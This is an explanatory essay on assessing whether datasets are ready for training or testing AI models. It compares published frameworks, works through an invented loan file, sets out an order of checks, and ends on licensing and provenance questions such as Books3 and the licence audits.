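# Data readiness for AI: what it means and how it is assessed

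## What data readiness means

Data readiness for AI is the degree to which a dataset is fit for training or testing a model for a stated use. A model here is a program that learns a pattern from examples and applies it to new cases. A dataset can be strong in one respect and very weak in another, though people often use "AI-ready" as a yes-or-no label.

Correct data is not necessarily ready for AI. Suppose a lender keeps a monthly table of loans and defaults for each branch, and the table is accurate, complete, up to date and free of duplicates. It would pass any ordinary check of data quality, and managers can safely rely on it. But it is nearly useless for training a model to judge whether a particular applicant will repay, because it contains only branch totals and no records of individual applicants. The UK government explains in *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets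 ready for AI* (2026) that aggregation removes the detail and variance a model needs for learning, so the curated tables behind dashboards are generally unsuitable for training. The lender's raw loan records would probably be more useful, even with typing errors.

### Some basic terms

A dataset is a stored collection of examples. In a table, each row is usually one example, such as one loan or one patient. A feature is an input column, such as the applicant's income, and a label is the answer that the model learns to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. Many scientists say "target" instead of "label". *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues, 2026) gives the stock example of a picture of a cat, which needs a text label stating that it shows a cat. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. Unsupervised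 methods don't need labels. They can, for instance, sort similar pictures into clusters, so a dataset with no labels may be ready for clustering but not for prediction.

Developers normally divide their examples into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Developers then compare several versions on the validation set and choose one. They keep the test set back until the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases. If the same loan is in both the training set and the test set, the model can score well by having memorised it, and the estimate may be too high. This is why the definition covers testing as well as training. In *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (2026), written at the Open Data Institute in London, Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues warn that poor evaluation data can lead developers to overestimate a model's accuracy.

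### Quality, FAIR data and prepared organisations

Data quality, in the narrow sense, means that values and labels are present, correct, current and not unintentionally duplicated. Readiness includes quality but is broader. *Data Readiness for AI* (Hiniduma, Byna and Bez, 2024), a survey of more than 140 papers, treats completeness, duplicates, correctness and timeliness as one part of readiness. It also includes concerns that became prominent with machine learning, such as whether some classes are much rarer than others, which features are relevant to the prediction, and how much the data reveal about individuals. Weigel and colleagues do not use "high quality" as a criterion, because a fault that makes data unusable for one purpose may be harmless for another. They instead ask for facts, such as how many values are missing and how they were handled.

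Readiness also differs from compliance with the FAIR principles, a 2016 standard under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can be formally FAIR while its critical fields are empty, as Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data*, their assessment of a nuclear physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. Majithia and colleagues add that the principles offer no help with bias, or with formatting data for a training pipeline. Panta and colleagues also hold that data must be FAIR before they can be AI-ready. That seems right for a national laboratory, whose data strangers are supposed to find and reuse. As a general rule it looks too strong: a bank can train a perfectly good model on an internal file that has no permanent identifier and appears in no public catalogue. (Fairness, one of the dimensions of readiness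 below, is about groups of people and has nothing to do with the acronym.)

An organisation's general preparedness for AI, which consists of its people, processes and culture, is distinct from the readiness of its data. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) presents this preparedness as a condition that must hold before data can be AI-ready. But a dataset can be fit or unfit however well its owner is run, so the two deserve separate judgements. Still, they overlap. The UK government's guidelines count governance, resources and working practices as one of four pillars of AI-ready data, and one of its cases suggests why. A team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted to analyse public consultations with AI, but aligning privacy notices across several departments took more than a year before the analysis could start. The cause was organisational, but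 it also affected the readiness of the data, which was not yet cleared for the intended use.

### How the idea developed

The notion of readiness grew out of research on business databases. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) argued that firms trying to improve their data focused too narrowly on accuracy. Borrowing from the literature on product quality, they defined data quality as fitness for use by the people who consume the data, and then surveyed those people. In the first survey, 137 respondents produced 179 attributes of good data. In the second, 355 business school graduates rated 118 attributes for importance. They rated accuracy highest, but put 99 of the 118 at or above the middle of the scale. Wang and Strong's final framework separates intrinsic quality, which data have in their own right, from contextual quality, which can be judged only in relation to a particular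 task. It has two further categories, for representation and access. Disagreements about what readiness means still center on the difference between intrinsic and contextual quality.

The phrase "data readiness levels" appeared in 2013 in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Data Readiness Levels Discussion Document*, where US agencies proposed seven grades for experimental data and model predictions. Lawrence's *Data Readiness Levels* (2017) used the same name for a scheme meant for every field, modelled on NASA's technology readiness scale. Lawrence complained that projects are planned around data that a partner says exist but nobody has examined, with no money budgeted for preparing them. He proposed three bands, for data that are accessible, data that faithfully record what they are supposed to record, and data suited to a particular task.

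Lawrence had recently run into the problem himself when he tried to turn the website of a series of conference proceedings into a table that analysis software could load. There were only 3,198 papers, all in electronic form, with no privacy or ownership issues. He expected to finish in some spare weekend hours, but it took about six working days. He offers this as an anecdote and had no systematic evidence on how much the levels would help.

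Later work moved from levels towards documents and measurements. In *Data Readiness Report* (2020), a proposal from IBM Research, Afzal, Rajmohan C and colleagues wanted every dataset to come with a record of its measured properties and every repair made to it, so that the next analyst need not repeat the work. They say, without citing a source, that data scientists spend about 80% of their time on preparation. In the 2024 survey, Hiniduma and colleagues sorted the scattered metrics into six groups. A metric here is a computable quantity, or a class assigned by a fixed rule, that represents some part of readiness. None of this work has produced a standard, and in September 2026 Panta and colleagues found no accepted definition of when a dataset is AI-ready.

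Governments are already working to make their data ready for AI. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an executive order of 24 November 2025, the US president directed the Department of Energy to build a platform for training scientific models on federal datasets. The order gave the Secretary of Energy 120 days to identify a first set of data and model assets, including their standardisation, metadata and provenance tracking. Metadata are structured information about a dataset, such as its units and licence; provenance is the record of where data came from and every change made to them since. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list uniform best practices for AI-ready data among the mission's tasks. In an April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, the department promises traceable datasets under standards that its laboratories will share. In Britain, the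 guidelines for government datasets came out in January 2026, and the Government Digital Service has been working with The National Archives on whether and how the archive's legal data can be made ready.

### The six dimensions

The groups in the survey by Hiniduma and colleagues are the practical components of data readiness. Their names vary between authors (organisation is sometimes called "structure", and value is sometimes called "impact"), but their content is fairly stable. It makes sense to assess governance first, since there is little point in measuring data that nobody is allowed to use.

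- Governance covers whether anyone may use the data for the purpose in hand, and how well their keepers protect privacy and security.
- Understandability is the extent to which a person or a program can learn from the documentation what the data are and how they came about.
- Quality is the presence, correctness and currency of values and labels, and the absence of unintended repetition.
- Organisation is the structure of the data, their division into training, validation and test sets, and the manner of their storage.
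- Fairness concerns how the data represent and label different groups of people.
- Value is what the data add to a model's performance.

### Does readiness depend on the use?

A good part of the literature implies that data can be AI-ready only for a particular task, so no agency can promise readiness on the basis of the data alone. For Lawrence, data enter the top band only once someone has defined a task, and the same dataset may be fully ready for predicting which customers will leave but a whole band lower for predicting who will respond to a special offer. *We Need to Talk About Data* (2021), a paper on language data, also states that the levels have meaning only with respect to a given task.

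Weigel and colleagues give the clearest example, which concerns gaps in the data. A sensor that records the temperature every hour may sometimes fail, and many forecasting models cannot accept missing values. A data manager who fills the gaps with estimates based on neighbouring hours therefore makes the series more useful for forecasting.

If someone else wants to train a model to fill such gaps, the manager's estimates make the data worse. The model will learn from them as though the sensor had measured them, and so will partly learn to copy the manager's method. Testing the model on those hours will show how well it agrees with that method, not how close it comes to the real temperature. Filling the gaps also removes the record of when the sensor tends to fail, and nobody can undo the damage if the manager kept no list of the estimated hours. Weigel and colleagues therefore fault an earlier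 Earth science checklist for including the question of whether all gaps have been filled, since filling them helps some users and hurts others.

The argument for defining readiness independently of a use is mostly practical, since publishers do not know who will use their data. If readiness depended on a particular use, a public archive could apparently do nothing to prepare its data until someone proposed one, which is absurd. Majithia and colleagues, who write for publishers, define AI-ready data by technical suitability, quality and adherence to standards, legal compliance and responsible collection, without reference to a particular task. Afzal and colleagues classify their report, and four of the five other kinds of dataset documentation they compare it with, as not specific to a task. Hiniduma and colleagues take a middle position, holding that quality, understandability, organisation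 and governance are independent of the AI method and that only value and fairness are specific to the use.

This middle position does not quite work. Quality is supposed to be independent of the use, but gap-filling is a question of quality, and the two uses conflict over it. Panta and colleagues define completeness as the fraction of *required* values that are present, and the use determines which values are required. Permission, likewise, is usually permission for some purpose. Anyone can count the blank cells in a table without knowing what the table is for, but nobody can tell from the count alone whether there are too many. Hiniduma and colleagues concede that universal thresholds are hard to determine.

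Weigel and colleagues make a better division, between how far a dataset fulfils a criterion and how much the criterion matters. An assessor can often establish fulfilment from the dataset and its documentation, but needs a concrete use to judge importance. Under their criterion for gaps, which fits this division, the publisher counts and documents the gaps, then either fills them by a declared method or explicitly leaves them missing. Data that meet this criterion could serve both the forecaster and the person building a gap-filling model, provided that each estimated value is marked so that later users can remove it. The criterion's short wording leaves open whether such marking is required.

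On this view, readiness depends on both the dataset and its intended use, and the publisher's role is to record the facts each user needs to judge it. This view also gives a reason to distrust single scores. Panta and colleagues report a separate result for each criterion, together called a readiness profile, because any fixed set of weights would apply one application's priorities to every assessment.

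### An invented loan file

A hypothetical lender wants a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. Its file has 10,000 rows, one for each past loan, with features such as income and a label of "repaid" or "defaulted". The borrowers are divided into groups A and B by a sensitive attribute, which is a property such as sex or ethnicity that one would check for unequal treatment.

| | Rows | Repaid | Defaulted |
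|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 7,360 | 640 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 1,640 | 360 |
| Whole file | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

In this invented file, borrowers repaid 92% of the loans to group A and 82% of those to group B. Group B makes up 20% of the rows but 30% of the lender's market. The difference in group B's share matters because the lender plans to use the model on everyone who applies. If it only wanted to rescore its existing borrowers, 20% would be the right share.

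Income is blank in 600 rows. In another 400 it is recorded as zero although the borrower had an income, perhaps because an old form stored an unanswered question as 0. Hiniduma and colleagues describe such entries as missing values in disguise, and a program that counts only blank cells will miss them. The invented file also contains 200 exact second copies of other rows, so it describes 9,800 distinct loans. All the counts in the table include the copies.

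## The published frameworks and how to choose among them

About a dozen published frameworks are available for assessing a dataset's readiness for AI. Some divide readiness into dimensions and attach metrics to them. Others define successive levels of readiness, and some are checklists or formal standards. A framework's form largely determines who can use it and what mistakes they are likely to make with it.

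### Frameworks built on dimensions

The six dimensions are very uneven because Hiniduma and colleagues built them from existing metrics and left out papers whose metrics were not quantifiable. Quality has measures of completeness, correctness, timeliness and mislabelling, and many more for images, speech and video. The survey's only measure of understandability is compliance with the FAIR principles, and its only example for governance is privacy leakage, meaning how much the data reveal about individuals. Hiniduma and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions need further metrics.

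Much of the same team set out a fuller scheme in *AI Data Readiness Inspector (AIDRIN) for Quantitative Assessment of Data Readiness* (Hiniduma, Byna and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a program for inspecting datasets. The scheme keeps the six dimensions as categories and adds a seventh for metrics that apply only to a particular AI application. The seven categories contain 26 items, such as outliers, provenance and security.

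Panta and colleagues also use seven categories and 26 sub-criteria in their assessment of GlueX, the nuclear physics experiment at Jefferson Lab, and these match the AIDRIN items one for one. They say they followed the AIDRIN taxonomy most closely, so the match is weak evidence that the categories are natural ones. They add a rule for computing or classifying each item. In the AIDRIN paper, timeliness means that data are up to date and relevant, which two people could easily judge differently. Panta and colleagues define it as freshness relative to an expected window or update schedule, which anyone can check once someone has set the window.

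METRIC, a framework for medical data that Schwabe and colleagues published in 2024, is narrower. It has 15 dimensions, drawn from a systematic review of the medical literature, according to *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Majithia and colleagues list its five main headings as measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. They describe it as a framework about bias and the intrinsic quality of data. None of the headings covers permission or storage, so a hospital would need to assess those another way.

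### Frameworks built on levels

Lawrence divides each of his three bands into numbered steps. The lowest, C4, is for what he calls hearsay data, which someone believes exist because, for example, the sales department ought to have a record. Data reach C1 when software can load them and the team has dealt with the legal and ethical constraints. In band B, analysts find out whether the records contain what people say they contain. They check how the file encodes missing values, whether the units are right, and whether a spreadsheet has turned gene names into dates. Band A starts with a defined task, and reaching A1 may take expert labelling or a new round of data collection.

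The bands are mainly a tool for budgeting. Lawrence imagines a project that fails because it hired too many statisticians and had them get the data to C1, which software engineers would have done better. *Data Science and Digital Systems* (2019) presents the levels as a common language for technical staff, managers and project planners. It also notes that many machine learning researchers have only dealt with data in band A, because they work with benchmarks or with data collected for their question. This may explain why they underestimate the work in the other bands.

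A dataset can also drop to a lower band. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) notes that plotting the data may reveal a privacy or ethical problem, which sends the data back to band C. Lawrence says two merged datasets need a new assessment, even if both have already passed, because medical records that are anonymous on their own can become identifiable when combined.

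Castelijns, Maas and Vanschoren built on Lawrence's bands in 2020 with their ABC framework, which defines the levels more concretely for machine learning. Weigel and colleagues describe it as a series of increasingly demanding tiers, from raw data collection to task-specific, ethical and legal suitability. Majithia and colleagues summarise it by four qualities: understandability, trustworthiness, optimisation and transparency. If legal suitability does come at the demanding end, the framework reverses Lawrence's order, which puts legal questions in the lowest band. Lawrence's order seems better to me as a plan of work, since a team that leaves the law until last may have cleaned data it cannot use.

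That is a matter of sequence. The most elaborate scheme of levels has a different problem, which is that it joins steps that need not go together. Brewer, Widener and colleagues (2025), in *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale*, wrote for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where scientists train large models on supercomputers. They interviewed scientists there and examined workflows from climate science, nuclear fusion, biology and health, and materials science. Their matrix crosses five levels (raw, cleaned, labelled, feature-engineered, fully AI-ready) with five processing stages:

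- *ingest*, which brings the data in;
- *preprocess*, which aligns them, for instance on a common map grid;
- *transform*, which normalises or anonymises them;
- *structure*, which extracts features and arranges the data in a standard layout;
- *shard*, which cuts them into many binary files that processors can read in parallel.

Each level adds one stage, so raw data involve only ingestion and fully ready data involve all five stages. Ten of the 25 cells are therefore empty.

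The invented loan file does not fit any single level of this matrix. Every row has a label, which belongs to level 3, but the file still has 200 duplicate rows and 400 false zeros, so it has not passed level 2. It would also need sharding to count as "fully AI-ready", although its 10,000 rows fit in one small file. Even scientific data does not always need labelling. One of the weather models that Weigel and colleagues discuss learns to predict future states of the same physical fields, so it needs no labels. The matrix describes the work at a supercomputing centre reasonably well, but it is a poor test of readiness elsewhere.

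### Checklists and standards

Weigel and colleagues wrote their 25 criteria for Earth and environmental science: six on data preparation, four on quality, seven on documentation, five on access and three on the targets, or labels. They took eleven directly from the FAIR principles so that people who had not yet applied those principles could also use the list. Most of the criteria require disclosure. Duplicates, for example, may stay in the dataset as long as the publisher flags them and documents the process. A dataset can therefore meet nearly every criterion and still be useless for a given model, but a developer could find that out quickly from its documentation. The working group considered a criterion for legal and ethical information but dropped it because the issues varied too much between fields. On these matters, the final list covers only a licence and a statement of whether the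 data's creators consent to AI use.

In the Open Data Institute's framework, Majithia and colleagues set out 13 criteria for publishers. Five cover the properties of the dataset, five cover metadata, and three cover the surrounding infrastructure, such as a web portal or an API (an interface through which programs can request data). A second version, from December 2025, adds a fourth component, governance, whose criteria include documented roles and a public point of contact. A follow-up study of ten open datasets (ODI, 2025) supports the infrastructure criteria with usage figures for English prescribing data, whose API handled 6.3 million calls in 2023, against 300,000 manual downloads. The comparison exaggerates the API's relative use, since a program may make thousands of calls to collect what one download delivers, but it shows that people use the API.

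Majithia and colleagues also rate three datasets and give each an overall verdict:

| Dataset | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not applicable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-2B (web images with captions) | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Not AI-ready |
| Human insulin entry, Protein Data Bank | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | AI-ready |
| ERA5 (global weather record) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AI-ready |

The image dataset fails and the insulin entry does not, even though the image dataset meets more criteria outright. The authors attribute this to its poor metadata. All three verdicts would also fit a rule that any outright failure disqualifies a dataset, but the authors do not state such a rule, and they say elsewhere that readiness is a spectrum. They also do not specify a task for any of the verdicts. The overall verdicts add very little to the ratings of individual criteria, which are useful to a publisher who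 wants to know what to fix.

The UK government based its four pillars on the institute's framework, so here too the resemblance is not independent support. The government's more original contribution is a 24-question self-assessment checklist, which starts with purpose and legal rights and goes on to metadata, unstructured data (such as documents and images) and long-term operation. The questions are good for finding out whether anyone is responsible for the data, but none of them requires a measured error rate. The closest question on quality is whether known issues and biases are documented, and a department that has never looked for errors could honestly answer yes.

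Formal standards cover more of the organisation around the data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data quality for analytics and machine learning, comes from a joint committee of two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC (2025) lists its parts:

- Part 1 explains the concepts.
- Part 2 covers measures of quality and how to report them.
- Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality.
- Part 4 gives guidance on training and evaluation data.
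- Part 5 is a governance framework.
- Part 6 is a technical report on visualisation.

Part 2 builds on older general standards (ISO/IEC, 2024). One of these is ISO/IEC 25012, which, according to Hou and colleagues, has 15 quality characteristics, ranging from accuracy to portability. BSI's *Artificial intelligence data quality for analytics and machine learning*, the British edition of Part 5, is written for organisations' governing bodies, which must direct and oversee the work.

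Companies such as SGS, a testing and inspection firm, sell certification against Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259. SGS's *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification* describes that part as setting requirements for a quality management process. A certificate is therefore evidence about how an organisation manages its data, but it does not establish that any particular dataset is fit for a given model.

### Mapping the frameworks onto the six dimensions

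The table follows each framework's own headings, and a dash means that the framework has no clearly corresponding heading. The levels fit only roughly, because each one mixes several dimensions. The ISO/IEC series does not fit the table because its parts are organised by an organisation's tasks, not by aspects of the data.

| Framework | Governance | Understandability | Quality | Organisation | Fairness | Value |
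|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Hiniduma and colleagues | Data governance | Understandability and usability | Data quality | Structure and organisation | Fairness and bias | Impact of data on AI |
| AIDRIN paper by Hiniduma and colleagues; Panta and colleagues | Governance | Understandability | Quality | Structural quality | Fairness and bias | Value |
| METRIC | – | – | Measurement process, timeliness, consistency | – | Representativeness | Informativeness |
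| Lawrence | Band C (law, ethics) | – | Band B | Band C (formats, loading) | Bands B and A (biased collection) | Band A |
| ABC | Legal and ethical tier | Understandability, transparency | Trustworthiness | – | – | Task-specific tier |
| Brewer and colleagues | Anonymisation | Metadata enrichment | Cleaning, labelling | Structure, shard | – | Feature extraction |
| Weigel and colleagues | Access (licence, consent) | Documentation; provenance | Preparation, quality, targets | Access (file formats) | Quality (bias) | – |
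| Majithia and colleagues | De-identification; legal information; governance (second version) | Metadata | Semantic consistency | File format; infrastructure | Class and source imbalance | – |
| UK government | Pillars 3 and 4 | Pillars 2 and 3 | Pillar 2 | Pillar 1 | Pillar 4 (bias notes) | – |

None of the three checklists has a heading for value. This makes sense, since they were written largely for people who supply data, and a supplier usually has no model to test the data on. But a dataset can pass every item without anyone having asked whether it helps a model predict anything.

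The frameworks differ most in how they classify labels. Hiniduma and colleagues put wrong labels under quality in their survey, but in the AIDRIN paper from the same year they put the availability and correctness of labels under value. Weigel and colleagues give labels their own group because someone other than the data's owner often adds them years later, and that work needs its own quality control.

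The frameworks also differ on where to put measurement uncertainty. Panta and colleagues put it under value, while Weigel and colleagues put it under quality. Class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than another, comes under fairness in the survey and among the general properties of a dataset in the Open Data Institute's framework. The invented loan file has one default for every nine repaid loans, which may make defaults hard to learn but is not in itself unfair to anybody. Panta and colleagues keep class imbalance under fairness even for particle physics, where the rare class is a rare process, because they argue that the mathematics is the same.

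I doubt that these disagreements have a right answer, but they matter when an assessor combines frameworks or compares two reports. A dataset with bad labels would get a poor result for quality in one report and a good one in the other, which would record the fault under value. If the assessor takes quality from the AIDRIN paper and value from the survey, nobody checks the labels. The remedy is to compare results item by item rather than by heading.

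### Do four of the dimensions hold for any AI method?

Hiniduma and colleagues claim that every dimension except fairness and value is "agnostic to the AI method". As we have seen, this does not hold when the use changes. Whether readiness also depends on the method is a separate question, since two teams may want to predict the same thing with different kinds of model.

Organisation is the clearest counterexample, because the right layout depends on the method. Brewer and colleagues explain that in materials science, graph neural networks need atomic structures as graphs, which record atoms and the bonds between them. A model that takes a plain table cannot use that layout, even though the material and the property to be predicted may be the same. Quality also depends on the method to some extent. The 600 blank incomes in the loan file rule out methods that cannot accept missing values,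 but some methods based on decision trees can handle blanks directly.

The use cases collected by Weigel and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Scientists rated how important each criterion was to a study they had carried out. For a network that detects faulty sensor readings, several quality criteria were irrelevant, because the network had to learn the irregularities. For a model of plankton images that learns from huge numbers of unlabelled examples, information about preparation and quality mattered less than in the other studies. These ratings are only suggestive, because there were just seven studies and they differed in task, method and data, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from the method.

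Understandability and governance depend less on the model. Documentation is useful with any algorithm, and permission to use the data rarely depends on which one is chosen. In Weigel and colleagues' study of sinkholes by the Dead Sea, none of the criteria for documentation or access was essential, because the team included people who had helped acquire the data and could explain them. Some governance measures do depend on the model, however. The AIDRIN paper by Hiniduma and colleagues mentions privacy metrics that assess the risk from one specific model.

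The claim also fails in the other direction, because some measures of fairness and value don't depend on a model. Group B's share of the rows in the loan file is a measure of fairness, and it is 20% whichever model the lender trains. Mutual information, one of the measures of value that Panta and colleagues list, expresses how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Calculating it requires a label but no model.

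Classifying individual metrics by the inputs needed to compute them is more accurate. Counts of blank cells, exact duplicates and members of each group need only the data. Class imbalance and mutual information also need a label. Measuring how much a single row influences a model requires a trained model, and the result may change with a different model. A publisher can supply the results that need only the data and should leave the rest to the developer.

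### Which form suits whom

For a *publisher* who does not know who will use the data, the list by Weigel and colleagues is probably the best starting point. A publisher can act on its criteria, and few of them are specific to Earth science. Majithia and colleagues fairly object that the AIDRIN categories can be used to assess data but don't explain how to design or publish data. Their own framework is the better choice for an agency that also runs the portal and the API.

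A *model developer* has the data at hand and a definite task. The 26 sub-criteria of Panta and colleagues suit this case because each comes with something to compute or classify. The developer can drop any that do not apply. For example, consent and anonymisation have little bearing on particle detectors, but Panta and colleagues kept them so that the framework would work in other fields. The weakness of metrics is that people tend to measure what is easy to measure, so they may record that a file is nearly complete but miss that its licence makes it unusable.

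Levels suit a project manager, who has to decide whom to hire and when. A rating such as "C3" is crude, but it could stop a manager from hiring statisticians before the data are ready for them. Levels leave out too much information to be used for the assessment itself.

An *auditor* needs results that another auditor would reproduce. Panta and colleagues require every verdict to be reproducible, comparable over time and traceable to the data or to a recorded rule, so they exclude assessments based only on questionnaires. That seems too strict for governance, where much of the evidence is contracts and consent forms, but an auditor should at least ask for the document behind each "yes". The UK government's questions, with evidence attached to every answer, would cover purpose, rights and responsibility, and Panta and colleagues' metrics could cover the data.

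A single overall score serves none of these users well. Hou and colleagues calculated one for each of 21 public construction datasets from 30 attributes, and the scores ranged from 0.720 to 0.964. If all 30 attributes counted equally and each was scored from 0 to 1, a dataset that was perfect except that nobody had permission to use it would score 29/30, or about 0.967, higher than any of the 21.

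### The statement of use

The first step in using any framework should be to write down what the data are for. Hiniduma and colleagues advise starting from the application's objective and constraints before choosing any metrics. The UK government opens its checklist with which task the data will support, whether the outputs affect individuals, which uses are out of scope, and who approves AI uses. I would add which population the model will serve and when it makes its prediction.

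For the invented loan file, the statement might read:

> When someone applies for a loan, the model will estimate the probability that they will default, using only information the lender has at that moment. It will cover all applicants across the lender's whole market. A loan officer will see the estimate and make the decision. Nobody may use the model for marketing or to set interest rates. The head of lending is responsible for the model and must approve any change of use.

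Each sentence settles something the assessor would otherwise have to guess. The one about timing rules out any column that staff fill in after paying out the loan, such as a count of payment reminders. Such a column would cause leakage, because the model would learn from information that does not exist when someone applies. The sentence about the market confirms that group B's share of the rows is too small. Because the outputs affect individuals, errors that might be tolerable in a regional forecast need closer scrutiny here.

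There is a reasonable objection to starting this way. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* observes that organisations commonly begin with a target task, although they need fairly ready data to judge whether it is feasible. The lender may discover, for example, that its records cannot support the prediction it wanted. The assessor should still write the statement, but treat it as a dated draft. If the use changes, the assessor should revise the statement and check permission again, because the existing permission may cover only the original purpose.

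A publisher can write a broader version that names a family of uses and the main uses the data would not support. According to the UK government's guidelines, the Open Data Institute distinguishes three families (information retrieval, classical machine learning and generative AI), each with its own requirements.

### A suggested order of checks

An assessor should start with the checks that have the highest chance of stopping the project per day spent. Suppose check *i* takes *c*ᵢ days and has probability *p*ᵢ of ending the assessment, independently of the others. Doing check 1 and then check 2 takes an expected *c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₂ days, and the reverse order takes an expected *c*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*c*₁ days. The first order has the shorter expected time whenever *p*₁/*c*₁ is greater than *p*₂/*c*₂.

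Suppose a permission check takes one day and has a 20% chance of stopping the project, while a trial model takes ten days and has a 30% chance. Checking permission first takes an expected 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 days, and building the trial model first takes 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 10.7 days. Checking permission first is therefore faster on average, even though the trial model is more likely to stop the project. Finding out whether permission exists is quick, but obtaining it may take more than a year, as the British team with the consultation data learned.

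Real checks also depend on one another, and this mostly fixes the rest of the order:

1. **Governance.** Establish whether anyone may use the data for the stated purpose. This takes a few documents and can end the matter.
2. **Understandability.** Read the documentation before computing anything. Without it, nobody can tell whether a zero in the income column means no income or no answer.
3. **Quality.** Count missing values, duplicates and wrong labels. Every later figure depends on these.
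4. **Organisation.** Check the structure and divide the data into training, validation and test sets. If the lender did this before removing its 200 duplicates, copies of the same loan could end up in both the training set and the test set.
5. **Fairness.** Compare the groups, now that the rows and labels are reasonably trustworthy.
6. **Value.** Train trial models. This usually costs the most, and errors left over from the earlier steps would distort the result.

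An assessor need not follow this order rigidly. Counting the rows, labels and groups takes minutes and is worth doing as soon as the rules allow anyone to open the file. If the lender had found 12 defaults instead of 1,000, it could have stopped there. The assessor may also need to return to an earlier step. For example, if the assessor finds customers' medical details in a free-text column during the quality check, they should resolve the question of permission again before continuing.

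## Checking permission, privacy and security (governance)

An assessor needs to find out how the owner obtained the data, what licence or consent covers the intended use, whether anyone could identify the people in the data, who has access, and what the owner must keep or delete. A program can calculate some aspects of the identification risk and check access logs. The other questions require someone to read the contracts, notices and licences, and sometimes a lawyer to interpret them.

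Readiness software checks only a small part of governance. Hiniduma and colleagues divide governance into collection, processing, application, security and privacy, but the 2024 version of their program, AIDRIN, covered only privacy. Its current documentation lists six governance metrics, all of which measure the risk of re-identifying people. Stolen medical records could score well on all six if someone had made the ages and postcodes less precise, because the metrics don't check how the data was obtained.

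### How the owner obtained the data

The dataset Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library, yet it circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. Whoever attached that licence had no right to license the books. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

The dispute over such books reached an American court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The court held that training on the books was fair use, a US exception that permits some copying without permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026. Because a settlement sets no precedent, it did not change the law on training.

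That law is still unsettled. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, contrast two decisions from 2025, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, and note that the outcome depends largely on whether the new work competes with the original. The judge in *Kadrey* found fair use in June, as the *Bartz* court did the same month, but said that copying works to train AI would often be illegal. The court in *Ross* rejected the fair use defence of a company that had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. It noted that the tool was not generative AI, so the ruling does not settle the question for generative models.

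An assessor can't settle whether a use of data is fair use, but can record the facts that the answer depends on. For each source, these are where the copy came from, when and how the owner got it (by purchase, download, scraping or transfer from a partner), on what terms, whether copies remain, and whether the model would compete with the source. This is easy for the invented lender because its rows come from its own application forms. If it had bought a column of credit scores from another company, that column would need its own entry.

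### What the licence covers

A licence is the rights holder's permission, with conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow nearly any use, as long as the user keeps the licence text and notices. Share-alike licences require adaptations to carry the same terms. Others forbid commercial use, and some licences written for machine learning forbid particular applications, such as surveillance.

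Most people read the licence from a tag on the website that hosts the dataset, and those tags are often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning (further training of an existing language model). Annotators gathered every licence statement they could find on hosting sites and in papers, looked for one that applied to the data rather than the accompanying code, and classified the permitted use. The three platforms compared in the audit listed no licence for 69–72% of the datasets. The manual search reduced that share to about 31%.

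Longpre and colleagues also report that the platforms' labels were too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures count a blank as more permissive than a restriction. On GitHub, 374 of the 544 cases were blanks, which would mislead only a user who took silence for consent. A company that wants to train a commercial model needs to know how often a label allowing commercial use is right. Their counts give the answer:

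| Platform | Labelled for commercial use | Confirmed | No licence found | Restricted to non-commercial or academic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 349 (67%) | 112 (22%) | 58 (11%) |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 (38%) | 164 (35%) | 122 (26%) |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 (89%) | 31 (9%) | 7 (2%) |

So in 2023 a label allowing commercial use on Hugging Face was usually wrong or unsupported, at least for this kind of dataset. Contributors had often copied the code's licence onto the data. Of the 1,289 datasets with no licence listed on Hugging Face, 677 turned out to allow commercial use, so it is worth spending an hour searching for a licence before rejecting a dataset.

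The sources disagree about what to do if the search finds no licence. Longpre and colleagues argue that creators who attached no licence imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as open to commercial use, depending on the jurisdiction and how much risk they will accept. Jewitt and colleagues say that the rights holder keeps full copyright by default. Jewitt and colleagues' rule is safer, because where copyright exists, the lack of a licence does not give permission. Longpre and colleagues' argument is strongest when the dataset's creator only compiled other people's text and may have no copyright in the result, but the original writers may still have rights.

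Later audits tracked what happens to licences when datasets are used in models and models are used in software. One group at Queen's University in Canada produced these audits, so their matching findings do not independently confirm each other.

- Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, and traced popular models into about 136,000 software repositories. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, a permissive licence replaced restrictive terms.
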